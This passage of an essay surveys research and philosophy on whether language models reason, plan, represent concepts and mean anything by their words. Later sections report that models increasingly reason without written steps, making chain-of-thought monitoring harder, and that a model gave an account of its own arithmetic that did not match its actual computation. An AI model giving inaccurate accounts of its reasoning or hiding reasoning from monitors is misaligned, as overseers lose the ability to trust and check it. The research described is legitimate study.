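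The opposite fallacy is to infer from a right answer that the model worked it out. Millière and Buckner point out that models memorise some of their training text word for word, although they also write text that appears nowhere in it. A careful sceptic will say that models succeed on problems that resemble the ones they trained on and fail on others. This is a reasonable hypothesis about trained models, and researchers can test it by changing the problems.

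### Knowing a language and using it

Fedorenko, whose research Riley relied on, takes a more cautious view of language models than he does. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023; revised 2024), which she co-wrote, distinguishes two abilities. *Formal linguistic competence* is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, including knowing that "a days" is wrong but "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine. *Functional linguistic competence* is the ability to use language in the world, which also takes reasoning, knowledge of facts, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people.

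They found that models had nearly mastered the forms of English. One model, trained on about as much text as a child might hear, scored 86 percent on a test of telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, compared with 89 percent for people. Their functional competence was much less consistent. The 2020 model GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but had trouble with three-digit ones, and its successor GPT-4 still struggled with large numbers. Models could also produce sentences that didn't fit the ones before, as in "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." Some models seemed to pass tests of false belief but did worse than chance when researchers added controls, such as having someone tell the character that the object had moved.

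Mahowald and colleagues warned against assuming that whatever is good at language must be good at thinking, and Riley's essay is a useful reminder of this. They also warned against dismissing a model of language because it reasons badly. They said explicitly that a model trained only on language might acquire functional competence, which includes reasoning, since people convey so much of what they know through language. They expected that such a model would need, or at least benefit from, separate mechanisms for language and for reasoning, which engineers could build in or which might develop during training. They doubted that training a single model only to predict words would be enough.

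After training on word prediction, the most advanced models now go through a further stage that teaches them to write out a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. According to Millière and Buckner, these models consistently do better at reasoning tasks than models without this training, and writing out steps lets them solve problems they could not solve in a single pass through the network. In this respect a model may depend on language more than an adult human does. It resembles people as Frege pictured them, needing symbols to hold on to their thoughts.

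### Passing the meaning on

Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) propose in *What does it mean to understand language?* that the brain's language network on its own achieves only shallow understanding. It combines the words of a sentence into a meaning that stays much the same in a paraphrase or another language, but "it only knows how people talk about" things. One piece of evidence is that it responds as strongly to Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sentence about Sally walking her dog in the park.

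They propose that deep understanding requires the language network to pass information to other parts of the brain, which build a model of what the sentence describes. For example, someone who reads "The man transfers the wet glue from one piece of wood to another" may work out whether he scraped the glue off with a knife or pressed the two pieces together, a detail that isn't in the sentence. The evidence is strongest for understanding other minds. An area on the right side of the brain responds when people read a story in which they must infer what a character believes, but not when a similar story calls for an inference about a physical object. For most other areas the evidence is weaker, and some studies have found none.

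Casto and colleagues say that early language models such as GPT-2, from 2019, could be stuck at the shallow stage, which might seem to help Riley's argument. But they add that larger models trained only on text can develop specialised parts for language and for other kinds of cognition, as the brain does. They leave open whether a model needs extra components to understand deeply. They also suggest that people often get by with shallow understanding, for instance when they exchange pleasantries with a doctor's receptionist. So a model isn't different from us just because it sometimes produces suitable words without thinking about what they describe.

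### A Millennium problem

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The problem is to determine whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions, or whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down. Many mathematicians have criticised the claim, according to the introduction to the sociologist Harry Collins's essay *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*. But the case that language models can reason mathematically doesn't rest on this result alone. Millière and Buckner had already noted that models were getting better at advanced competition problems that require valid step-by-step proofs.

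A proof-checking program rejects a proof if even one step doesn't follow, whereas a legal brief can contain a plausible but false sentence and still look like a brief. A model could make many attempts at a proof and keep the one that works, but there are so many possible sequences of steps that it would never find a long proof by stringing together plausible sentences at random. Something has to guide it towards steps that help. It also can't copy a proof from its training text if nobody has published one.

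Success at proofs is therefore strong evidence against the claim that such systems can only emulate communication. It also counts against another argument that Landymore reports. David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, used a mathematical formula to conclude that, under current design principles, AI can't be more creative than an average person. But the average person can't solve advanced competition problems, let alone a Millennium problem.

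Riley could reply that such systems aren't purely models of language, because developers also train them in other ways. His conclusion may then still hold for systems trained only to predict text. But ChatGPT and the other chatbots he named had already received further training when he wrote, so his argument would no longer apply to them.

Riley had another argument that doesn't depend on neuroscience. As Slashdot's *'AI Can't Think'* summarises it, people create new knowledge when they become dissatisfied with their current metaphors. Riley thought a language model can recombine what we already know but remains "forever trapped in the vocabulary we've encoded in our data". Collins makes a related claim in his essay, that AI can't make genuine scientific discoveries unless it takes part in the community of scientists. He accepts that computers can make discoveries that humans can't, as long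 as the data are clean or the rules are fixed. But scientists also have to decide what counts as data, and they do it by inventing new ways of talking with one another.

The Navier–Stokes result doesn't refute Collins, because the rules of proof are fixed. But his standard is for scientific discovery, and it would be much too high for thinking, since most people think without ever helping to invent the vocabulary of a science.

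### What success leaves open

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell emphasises how uneven these abilities are. Her Yale Review essay *Jagged Intelligence* describes tests in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, though five of these are smaller than average. The size of the kiwis doesn't affect the total, which is 190. Every model in the 2025 tests did substantially worse when such details were added. Those models are now old, but Mitchell is still right that one skill usually predicts similar skills in people and often doesn't in AI systems. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) presents her as explaining why AI doesn't think or reason *like humans*. Uneven results are good evidence for that claim, but a system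 could still reason in a different way from humans.

Whether a language model can reason depends partly on what we mean by "reason". Millière and Buckner describe a demanding account, due to the philosopher Paul Boghossian, on which a thinker reasons only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion. Less demanding accounts require only that a system apply the same procedure whatever the subject matter, as when we infer "B" from "A" and "if A, then B". Success at proofs is good evidence that models can reason in roughly this second sense, at least in mathematics, but it doesn't show that they take their premises to support their conclusions.

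We also can't settle this by reading a model's chain of thought. In some experiments, the validity of the written steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the answer was right, and models could even do better after training on nonsensical steps. Human reasoning isn't purely formal either. People accept invalid arguments more readily when they find the conclusion believable, and researchers have found the same bias in language models.

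Understanding is harder to test than reasoning because, as Casto and colleagues admit, researchers don't agree on how to measure its depth from behaviour, even in people. In pure mathematics, someone who can prove what follows from the definitions may already understand most of the subject. In other fields, people can more easily reason correctly without understanding what they are reasoning about. For example, the Navier–Stokes equations describe how water moves, but a mathematician who had never seen, touched or heard of water could still prove theorems about them.

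## Do language models settle what to say before they choose the words?

The woman with the bookshelf can only tell us what she remembers thinking before she spoke. Researchers who study a language model can record the numbers it computes to produce a word, change some of them, and see whether it writes something else, so they don't have to rely on its reports.

A language model does some computation before every word it writes, so prior computation alone is not evidence of thought. Because the model writes one token at a time, it could in principle start every sentence without having settled what the sentence will say. To show that it settles this first, researchers have to find an internal state that represents an idea several words before the model expresses it. They also have to show that the state represents the idea itself and not just a word the model has picked early.

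### Reading a state and changing it

The numbers that a model computes at each token are its *activations*. A *feature* is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to something specific, such as a place, a word or a rhyme. Researchers can look for a feature by training a *probe*, a small separate program, to predict a property from the activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular. In an *intervention*, they remove, strengthen or replace a feature and let the model continue running.

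A successful probe shows that the information is present, but as Millière and Buckner point out, it doesn't show that the model relies on it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, imagine a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably read many of its future tokens from its activations, even though the task requires no planning. So a probe tests only whether a state carries information, which is the first condition for an internal representation. An intervention tests the second condition, that the system uses the state because it carries that information.

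Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested both on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". To find out how, they built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million features that are easier to interpret. In the copy, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, although the word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Texas features then combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin".

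The researchers then intervened on the real model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model was using the Texas features to find the capital, although the researchers also found a shortcut that led directly from Dallas to Austin.

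A representation must also be able to be wrong. Otherwise, nothing inside the model could be true or false, and so nothing could have a proposition as its content. Suppose the Texas features sometimes activated when the question was about Tulsa, which is in Oklahoma. The model would use them to find the capital of Texas and answer "Austin". This use gives us a reason to say that the features represent Texas and that the model has got Tulsa wrong. If the features meant whatever activated them, they would mean "Texas, or wherever Tulsa is", and could never be wrong.

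The concept of Texas isn't true or false by itself either. The nearest proposition is that Dallas is in Texas, but the experiment found no separate state for it, only a state for Dallas that leads to a state for Texas. The fact that connects them may be built into the model's weights, much as the habit of bringing its queen out early was built into Dennett's chess program. On Fodor's account, the model would then behave as if it believed that Dallas is in Texas, without having an inner sentence with that content. An interpretationist would not need to find such a sentence to attribute the belief to the model.

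### A rhyme before the line

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected it to improvise the line and look for a rhyme at the end. The "rabbit" features also made the word "like" more probable, since a comparison is one way to end a line about hunger with "rabbit".

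When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model tended to end the next line with "habit" and wrote different words leading up to it. They also added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the added word 70 percent of the time. One poem opened with the moon's "gentle light", and its second line originally ended in "the peaceful night". With "green" added, the model instead wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme. In the carrot poem, this kind of change had an effect only at the line break.

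The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in the carrot poem, the model hadn't quite settled on an ending, because both candidates were active.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, looked for the same thing in 23 other models, with between 1 and 32 billion weights, using a simpler method. To move a model from one rhyme to another, they compared its average activations at the end of lines with each rhyme and added a multiple of the difference at a single token:

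change = 1.5 × (average for "-ight" lines − average for "-ing" lines)

After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", one model had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the change, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To check that the models had chosen the middle of the line to set up the rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from second lines the models had written and had the models fill it in without seeing the first line. All the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance.

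Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter test and got more modest results. They count a model as planning only if a state for a *particular* later word or concept both leads the model to write the word and shapes the words before it. They gave five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" next, rather than the more common "a", a model must already represent something like *accountant*. Only the largest of the five, with 14 billion weights, did this reliably. Removing the features for the planned word made the models less likely to write "an". In cases where a model had failed, making those features five times stronger often led it to write the right article. Some smaller models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

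Hanna and Ameisen found that even the larger Qwen-3 models, which could also rhyme couplets more than half the time, seldom planned far ahead. Maar and colleagues call planning universal, partly because they count the influence of a rhyming sound as well as that of a particular word. Their intervention worked in every model at the last word of the first line, but at the line break it had a pronounced effect in only two sizes of one company's models. Changing the last word might alter the model's record of which sound it has to match without altering any choice of an ending. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly concludes that a model with planning information doesn't necessarily hold it in one place, and that whether it does depends on the model's size and design.

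Even the best of these cases is limited evidence about thought. The model had "rabbit" ready at the line break because of how the word sounds. People who say "cool tart" for "tool cart" have also planned ahead, but they planned English words. To show that content comes before the words, we need to find a state that could have led to different words with the same meaning.

### One idea in three languages

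Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines which language, if any, Claude uses "in its head". Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In each language, the model used features for smallness and for opposites, which led to features for largeness. Separate features for the language of the question then helped select the word. Of the 27 features the researchers had identified as multilingual, 20 were active in all three cases.

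The researchers then changed one element at a time. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms from an English question, the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language it was using. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", also from an English question, it gave the opposite of "hot" in that language. When they replaced the features for the language, it still gave the opposite of "small", but in the new language.

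This is better evidence than the rhymes, because the same state led to different words depending on the language. The model can also recombine parts of the state. It can swap *small* for *hot* while keeping *opposite*, which gives it a little of the flexibility that Fodor used mentalese to explain. But the researchers tried only a few combinations, and sometimes had to make a feature several times stronger than normal before the output changed.

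The model may think in English and translate. Lindsey and colleagues report that English is the default in some respects, since the shared features for largeness are often connected more strongly to English words than to French or Chinese ones. Other researchers have found that models favour English internally, or that their shared representations are closest to English. Hanna and Ameisen found something similar when they gave Qwen-3 a Spanish description of a sea animal with eight tentacles. The model had to write the masculine article "el" before "pulpo", but the features for the planned word were ones that respond to the English word "octopus", which has no grammatical gender. The models did worse on this task than on choosing between "a" and "an".

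Lindsey and colleagues found that the features near the model's input and output are specific to a language, whereas those in the middle are more often shared between languages. They also found more sharing in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. These findings fit a shared state with stronger links to English better than they fit a hidden English sentence. If the model were translating from English, we would expect the English word to come first and words in other languages to depend on it.

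Like Fodor's mentalese, the shared features don't belong to any one public language, but they aren't innate. The model developed them while learning to predict text in many languages, presumably because it is more efficient to learn once that large is the opposite of small than to learn it separately for every language. So although the features are active before the model chooses a word in its answer, it acquired them through earlier exposure to words. If these features count as concepts, they are evidence against Fodor's claim that a learner must already be able to represent dogs to learn the word "dog". Fodor could reply that they aren't concepts, but then he would need a reason beyond flexible use to say that people's words express concepts.

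### Answers that never come out

A model may also carry information that it fails to put into words. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three models about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, the makers of products, the record labels of musicians and the authors of books. For each question, they collected 1,000 answers from the model, and added the correct answer if it wasn't among them. They then measured how well the model could tell right answers from wrong ones. If A is the set of correct answers and B the set of incorrect ones, the score for a question is:

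K = (number of pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher) / (|A| × |B|)

One ranking used the probability that the model would generate each answer, and another used the probability that it would output "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The researchers compared these rankings with a probe that read the model's activations after the model had processed the question and an answer. They had trained the probe on other questions, so the probe couldn't have learned the facts.

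For example, they asked one model which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.028 |
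| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.465 |

Pairing each of two correct answers with each of four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The model's probabilities put three of them in the right order (K = 0.375), and the probe put all eight in the right order (K = 1). Across the three models, the probe's average score was 40 percent higher than the best score based on what the model would write or say, with the gap ranging from 14 percent for one model to 57 percent for another. In 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2 percent when the researchers counted only cases where no other wording of the correct answer had appeared either and the model gave the answer a probability below 1 percent.

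Gekhman and colleagues compare this with having a word on the tip of your tongue. In both cases, recognition can succeed where recall fails. Brown and McNeill's students often recognized a word they couldn't recall, and Gekhman's models were better at judging a correct answer they were given than at writing it.

But someone with a word on the tip of their tongue notices that it is missing, while the model that wrote "BMW" three times out of four showed no sign of a gap. The question also gave the model the word "Volvo". The model failed to produce the fact that Volvo makes this vehicle, whereas a person who can't recall "sextant" may know all about the instrument. The experiment didn't test whether the models had partial information, such as the first letter of an answer they couldn't write.

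It is also doubtful that these models *know* the answers they never give. The probe shows that the activations contain information about the right answer, but not that the model uses it, and this information had little effect on what the model wrote. The model does use some of it, because asking whether an answer is true brought out more knowledge than asking for the answer. For the rest, it would be safer to say that the model carries information than that it has an unexpressed belief. The probe's scores also only rank the answers. It gave "Volvo Buses" a 46.5 percent chance of being correct, which is far above the other answers but too low to suggest conviction.

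This also does not show that the model has thoughts without words. The probe read the model's state only after someone had given the model a possible answer in words, so the state may be an evaluation of that answer rather than content the model had not yet put into words.

### Working without writing

Some models write out long chains of thought before they answer, but they can also reach intermediate results without writing them down. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "(4 + 5) * 3 ==" with "27". Lindsey and colleagues found features for the sum 4 + 5 that both pushed the model towards writing "9" and passed the nine on to the multiplication. The rest of the expression led the model to use the nine instead of writing it.

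The model added 36 and 59 in a less familiar way. One group of features estimated that the sum was near 92, while another computed that its last digit was 5 from the final 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which is how people explain addition but not what the model had done. Carruthers suspects that people, too, sometimes infer what they must have been thinking. In the model's case, researchers could compare the explanation with the process.

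Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tested how well 14 models could answer questions from 43 sets of tests immediately, without writing out any steps. The best model, GPT-5.5, correctly answered about half of the questions that take people roughly three minutes. This time has doubled about once a year since 2019, though the doubling time could be anywhere from 167 to 691 days. Some of the questions test memory for facts, and many of the human times are another model's estimates. Ward and colleagues also note that most progress since GPT-4 has come from writing steps out, so models still depend heavily on words for longer problems.

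The ability to work without writing is connected with how well a model predicts text. Researchers measure prediction by *perplexity*, which is lower the more probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next in a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if choosing among four equally likely tokens. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that progress in AI comes mostly from training better predictors, and that other methods make use of the intelligence that this training produces. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, found that models with lower perplexity after their first stage of training are better at reasoning without written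 steps. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects more evidence for this connection.

OpenAI says some changes to a model's design also help. In one design, called recurrent depth, the activations pass through the same layers several times before the model writes a token. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth and can do much more without written steps than the previous model could. However, *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that OpenAI does not attribute the improvement to this design.

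In these results, models that got better at predicting words also got better at reasoning, even when they couldn't write out their reasoning. This makes it harder to contrast prediction with reasoning, but it doesn't show that better prediction caused all of the improvement, since developers often improve a model's size, data and design together.

Time limits and test scores also don't show whether the reasoning is wordless. A model could use features for words much as a person silently says "carry the one" to herself without writing it down. The addition example does show wordless reasoning, at least for one small problem, because "somewhere near 92" and "ends in 5" were separate patterns of activation, not an unwritten sentence.

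### Understanding, or steps in predicting text?

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that findings like these are signs of understanding, which comes in three tiers:

1. *Conceptual understanding* is connecting the different ways in which the same thing can appear.
2. *State-of-the-world understanding* is connecting concepts into facts, and keeping track of facts that change.
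3. *Principled understanding* is grasping a rule that connects many facts, instead of memorising them one by one.

Their main example of the first tier is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in an earlier Claude model. It responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and its strongest responses were only to that bridge. When researchers strengthened the feature, the model steered every conversation to the bridge, even naming it as the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

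The shared features for *small* and *large* belong in the first tier, and the step from Dallas to Texas belongs in the second. For the third tier, Beckmann and Queloz mention *grokking*, in which a network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. After a long period without apparent progress, it suddenly does well on new examples too. The network often becomes simpler inside at the same time, which suggests that it has replaced the memorised examples with a rule.

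A state can be a step in predicting text and also represent something, just as a belief about a bridge can be a step in giving someone directions. On the sceptical reading, all of these states are only steps in predicting text. Beckmann and Queloz partly agree, since they think a model learns to tell the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge only because this helps it predict what comes next, and would never learn a distinction that didn't affect its predictions. But to show that a feature is *only* a step towards a word, the sceptic would have to show that it does nothing except make that word more likely.

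Some features clearly do more than record which words tend to follow which. The feature that helped to add 36 and 59 was also active in a table of costs, in a list of astronomical measurements, and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where it helped the model calculate the year of publication, 1995. The citation contained no instruction to add. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model wrote 1998 instead. A lookup table of word sequences would not have a single part with all these uses.

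A sceptic can fairly point out that these uses are patchier than a person's would be. The model reached Austin both by way of Texas and by a shortcut, and it added two numbers by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit. Beckmann and Queloz call these parallel mechanisms and conclude that models' understanding is radically different from ours. A person who understands addition would usually stop using a rough estimate once she had a method that always works.

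The sceptic could also accept that the features are representations but argue that they represent only text. The "rabbit" feature would then be about the word, its synonyms and translations, and the words that often appear with it, rather than about rabbits. Interventions can't settle this, because they show only what the model writes next, and either kind of representation could produce the same line about a starving rabbit.

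## Can a system trained only on text mean anything by its words?

If everything inside a language model is only about words, it is hard to see how what it writes could be about anything else. The problem of how words connect with things, called grounding, is older than language models.

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads to more symbols that the learner doesn't understand. Harnad thought it would be impossible to learn Chinese as a first language this way. Scholars who decipher ancient scripts do something almost as hard, but they already speak a language and know a good deal about the world. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) points out that someone who has learned enough words by other means can learn the rest from definitions. For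 example, a child who has seen horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a sentence.

Harnad was writing about programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he thought neural networks could be part of the solution. A network could learn which features distinguish horses from mules in visual input, and the system could then attach the name "horse" to those features. But a network that receives only text can attach the name only to more text. Mollo and Millière therefore argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that language models face a version of Harnad's problem, with lists of numbers in place of symbols.

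### The octopus and the room

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the same point in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict how each islander will reply. One day it cuts the cable and answers in place of one islander. It can manage small talk. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, and the octopus has nothing useful to say. Bender and Koller concluded that nobody can learn what words mean from their form alone. They defined meaning as the relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate with them.

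The story's prediction about performance now looks wrong, since current chatbots can give sensible advice about using sticks against a bear. The octopus had read only two people's messages, whereas a model learns from the writing of millions, including people who have encountered bears. But Bender and Koller can reply that an octopus that had read more would give better advice and still not know what a bear is.

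In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) argued that running a program is not enough for understanding, however skillfully the program handles symbols. He imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a book of rules in English for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in a story and some questions, and he uses the rules to pass back answers as good as a native speaker's. The story might be about a man who storms out of a restaurant because his hamburger is burnt. Searle correctly answers, in Chinese, that the man didn't eat it, without knowing that the story mentions a hamburger. He has everything that a program could give a computer, yet he doesn't understand Chinese. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* gives one of his key claims as "syntax doesn't suffice for semantics", which means that rules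 about the shape and order of symbols don't settle what the symbols mean.

One reply is that Searle is only a part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rules and the piles of writing, understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This answer assumes that if Searle doesn't understand Chinese, nothing that goes on in him does, which his critics deny. But his critics haven't shown that the system does understand, either. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) concludes only that, after Searle's argument, anyone who thinks a symbol-manipulating system can understand has to give some positive reason for thinking so.

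Philosophers have since offered several reasons to think that a model's words have meaning. Most of these reasons don't depend on whether the model understands anything, because a word might refer to something even if whoever produced it did not understand it.

### Chains that lead back to Peano

Suppose Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. The next day she repeats the claim to her teacher. The claim is false, because Gödel proved incompleteness, but it is still about Peano, an Italian mathematician. So she has referred to a man she has never met and about whom she has no true beliefs.

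Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen use this example to argue that language models can refer too. They rely on Saul Kripke's theory that a name refers through a chain of uses going back to when someone first gave the person or thing that name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, quote Mandelkern and Linzen's claim that a model learns from "forms with particular histories of meaningful use". If those histories connect Lucy's "Peano" to Peano, they may connect a model's "Peano" to him as well. The octopus's lack of contact with bears would then not stop it from referring to them, just as people today can refer to Aristotle without having met him.

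But Kripke thought that to be part of the chain, a speaker must intend to use the name for whatever the previous speaker used it for. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark lacks this intention, and so is not talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention can't be very demanding, since many speakers couldn't describe it. They admit that they have no clear argument that a model can have this intention, but they see none that it can't.

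Other philosophers argue that a model can refer without the intention. According to Millière and Buckner, Steffen Koch argues that a model's design can replace it, because developers build models to keep using words as people have used them, and Jessica Pepp argues that mechanical repetition is enough to pass on a reference. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* replies to Koch that training uses people's posts only as data about which words follow which, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books. The comparison doesn't fit a model that uses an internal state representing Texas to get from Dallas to Austin, since a count of "and" could do nothing similar. The essay also relies partly on ChatGPT's account of how it works, and such accounts can be wrong, as Claude's was when it explained how it did addition.

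The essay still concludes that ChatGPT's sentences can be true or false, because its designers intended it to produce true ones. A thermostat that displays 70.3 degrees has no intentions, but its reading is true or false because someone built it to show the temperature.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, prefers Gareth Evans's distinction between two kinds of people who use a name. *Producers* deal with the thing itself and can add to what the community knows about it, while *consumers* only pick up the information that goes with the name. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers of every name they use. This preserves part of the octopus story, because models would depend on people to keep words connected to things, but they would still be using the words. Evans thought that even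 a consumer must intend to take part in the practice of using a name, a condition Grindrod leaves out.

Names that many people share cause a further difficulty. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever propose that a system's name refers to the main source of the information associated with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the main source for "Muhammad" might be a famous boxer, so a chatbot that told another Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* describes a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an email account and receive messages addressed to "SAMUEL" from their bank's computer. Nobody at the bank has either man in mind, yet each message is for whichever of them filled in the form that it came from. This suggests that a chatbot that takes a name from a customer's record could refer to that customer in the same way, whatever it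 learned in training.

### Meaning on loan

Harnad compared the symbols in a computer to the words in a book, which get their meaning only from the people who read them. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald accept a version of this comparison for language models. They regard models as a cultural technology, like libraries or printing presses, whose output has borrowed meaning. Their view, which they call *bibliotechnism*, fits photocopiers well. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has the same meaning as the original, though the photocopier doesn't intend to say anything.

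Models also write sentences that nobody has written before, so they can't borrow the meanings of those sentences whole. But they could borrow the meanings of the words and the rules for combining them, which together would determine what each new sentence means.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye doubt that this is enough like photocopying. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If the training text and everything else stayed the same, a model would learn the same weights and write the same words. They argue that the model therefore responds to patterns in the text and not to what the text means. But a photocopier would also make the same marks whatever Carson had meant by them, and its copies would still have her meaning. The text also probably wouldn't stay the same, since what people write depends largely on what they believe about the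 world. If "hot" meant cold, they would write different things about soup.

Names a model makes up are a harder problem for bibliotechnism. Suppose a model draws a dragon out of slashes and brackets, calls the spike on its tail the "grindle", and later offers to make the grindle longer. The name seems to refer to the spike, but the model can't have borrowed that reference from its training text, because nobody there had used the word for this spike.

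Some new names do not need anyone to choose them. When a computer issues a number plate, the number identifies one car because people have set up a system for this. But no such system covers the grindle. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models may have intentions, if ascribing intentions to them best explains what they do. Pepp suggests that a model needs only a simpler ability to have a particular thing in mind. On either view, not all of a model's meaning is borrowed.

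### The meaning of "and"

A perpetual motion machine is impossible, so nobody has ever had contact with one, but people know what the phrase means. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill use examples like this to argue that meaning doesn't have to come from contact with things. They appeal to *conceptual role semantics*, the theory that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. People use these relations when they write, so a model could learn them from text without seeing anything.

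The theory works best for logical words. On this account, to mean *and* by a word is to be disposed to follow two rules:

1. From A and from B, infer "A and B".
2. From "A and B", infer A, and infer B.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that the same pattern is followed by an AND-gate, an electrical component whose output is on when both inputs are on and off otherwise. The pattern is the same whether "on" stands for truth, a high voltage or a bright lamp. So following the rules gives "and" its meaning only if A and B already express propositions, and whether they do is the point in dispute.

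The example of perpetual motion machines does not resolve this difficulty. We understand the phrase because we understand "motion" and "machine", and there are plenty of moving things and machines. The example shows that some concepts don't need contact with what they describe, which is consistent with the dictionary problem. Ned Block, who developed a version of the theory, also required a concept's role to begin with perception and end with action. A model that only reads and writes does not perceive or act in any ordinary sense.

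In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) begin instead with Robert Brandom's *inferentialism*. On this view, a claim's meaning depends on what it commits a speaker to and what would entitle someone to make it, under a community's norms. Someone who says that an apple is green all over, for example, can't also say that it is red. Brandom explains reference in terms of such commitments, rather than the other way round, so Arai and Tsugawa think his theory suits models that have no direct access to the world.

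They imagine replacing every "Apples are red" in a model's training text with "Apples are rainbow-coloured". The model would then probably write that apples are rainbow-coloured. They infer that truth for a chatbot depends on what it and the people it talks to accept, and that people's ratings of its answers reward it for following the norms and penalise it for breaking them. An unwelcome result is that if every rater approved of the sentence about rainbow-coloured apples, it would count as true, even though apples would look the same as before.

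Arai and Tsugawa admit that Brandom's theory doesn't fit language models perfectly. Brandom reserves concepts for rational beings who can reason with them, and he starts from whole propositions, whereas a model computes with continuous quantities. It is therefore unclear whether a model takes on commitments when it makes a claim, or only produces the words that someone with those commitments would use.

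### The company words keep

A model learns these relations from the words that appear near one another. The *distributional hypothesis*, which goes back to the linguists Zellig Harris and John Firth in the 1950s, says that we can represent a word's meaning by where it occurs in texts. In a very simple version, we count how often a word appears near certain others. Suppose that in some collection of texts "dog" appears 8 times near "bark" and once near "purr", "puppy" 4 times and once, and "cat" once and 7 times. We can treat each pair of numbers as an arrow and measure how closely two arrows point in the same direction:

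similarity(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (√(a₁² + a₂²) × √(b₁² + b₂²))

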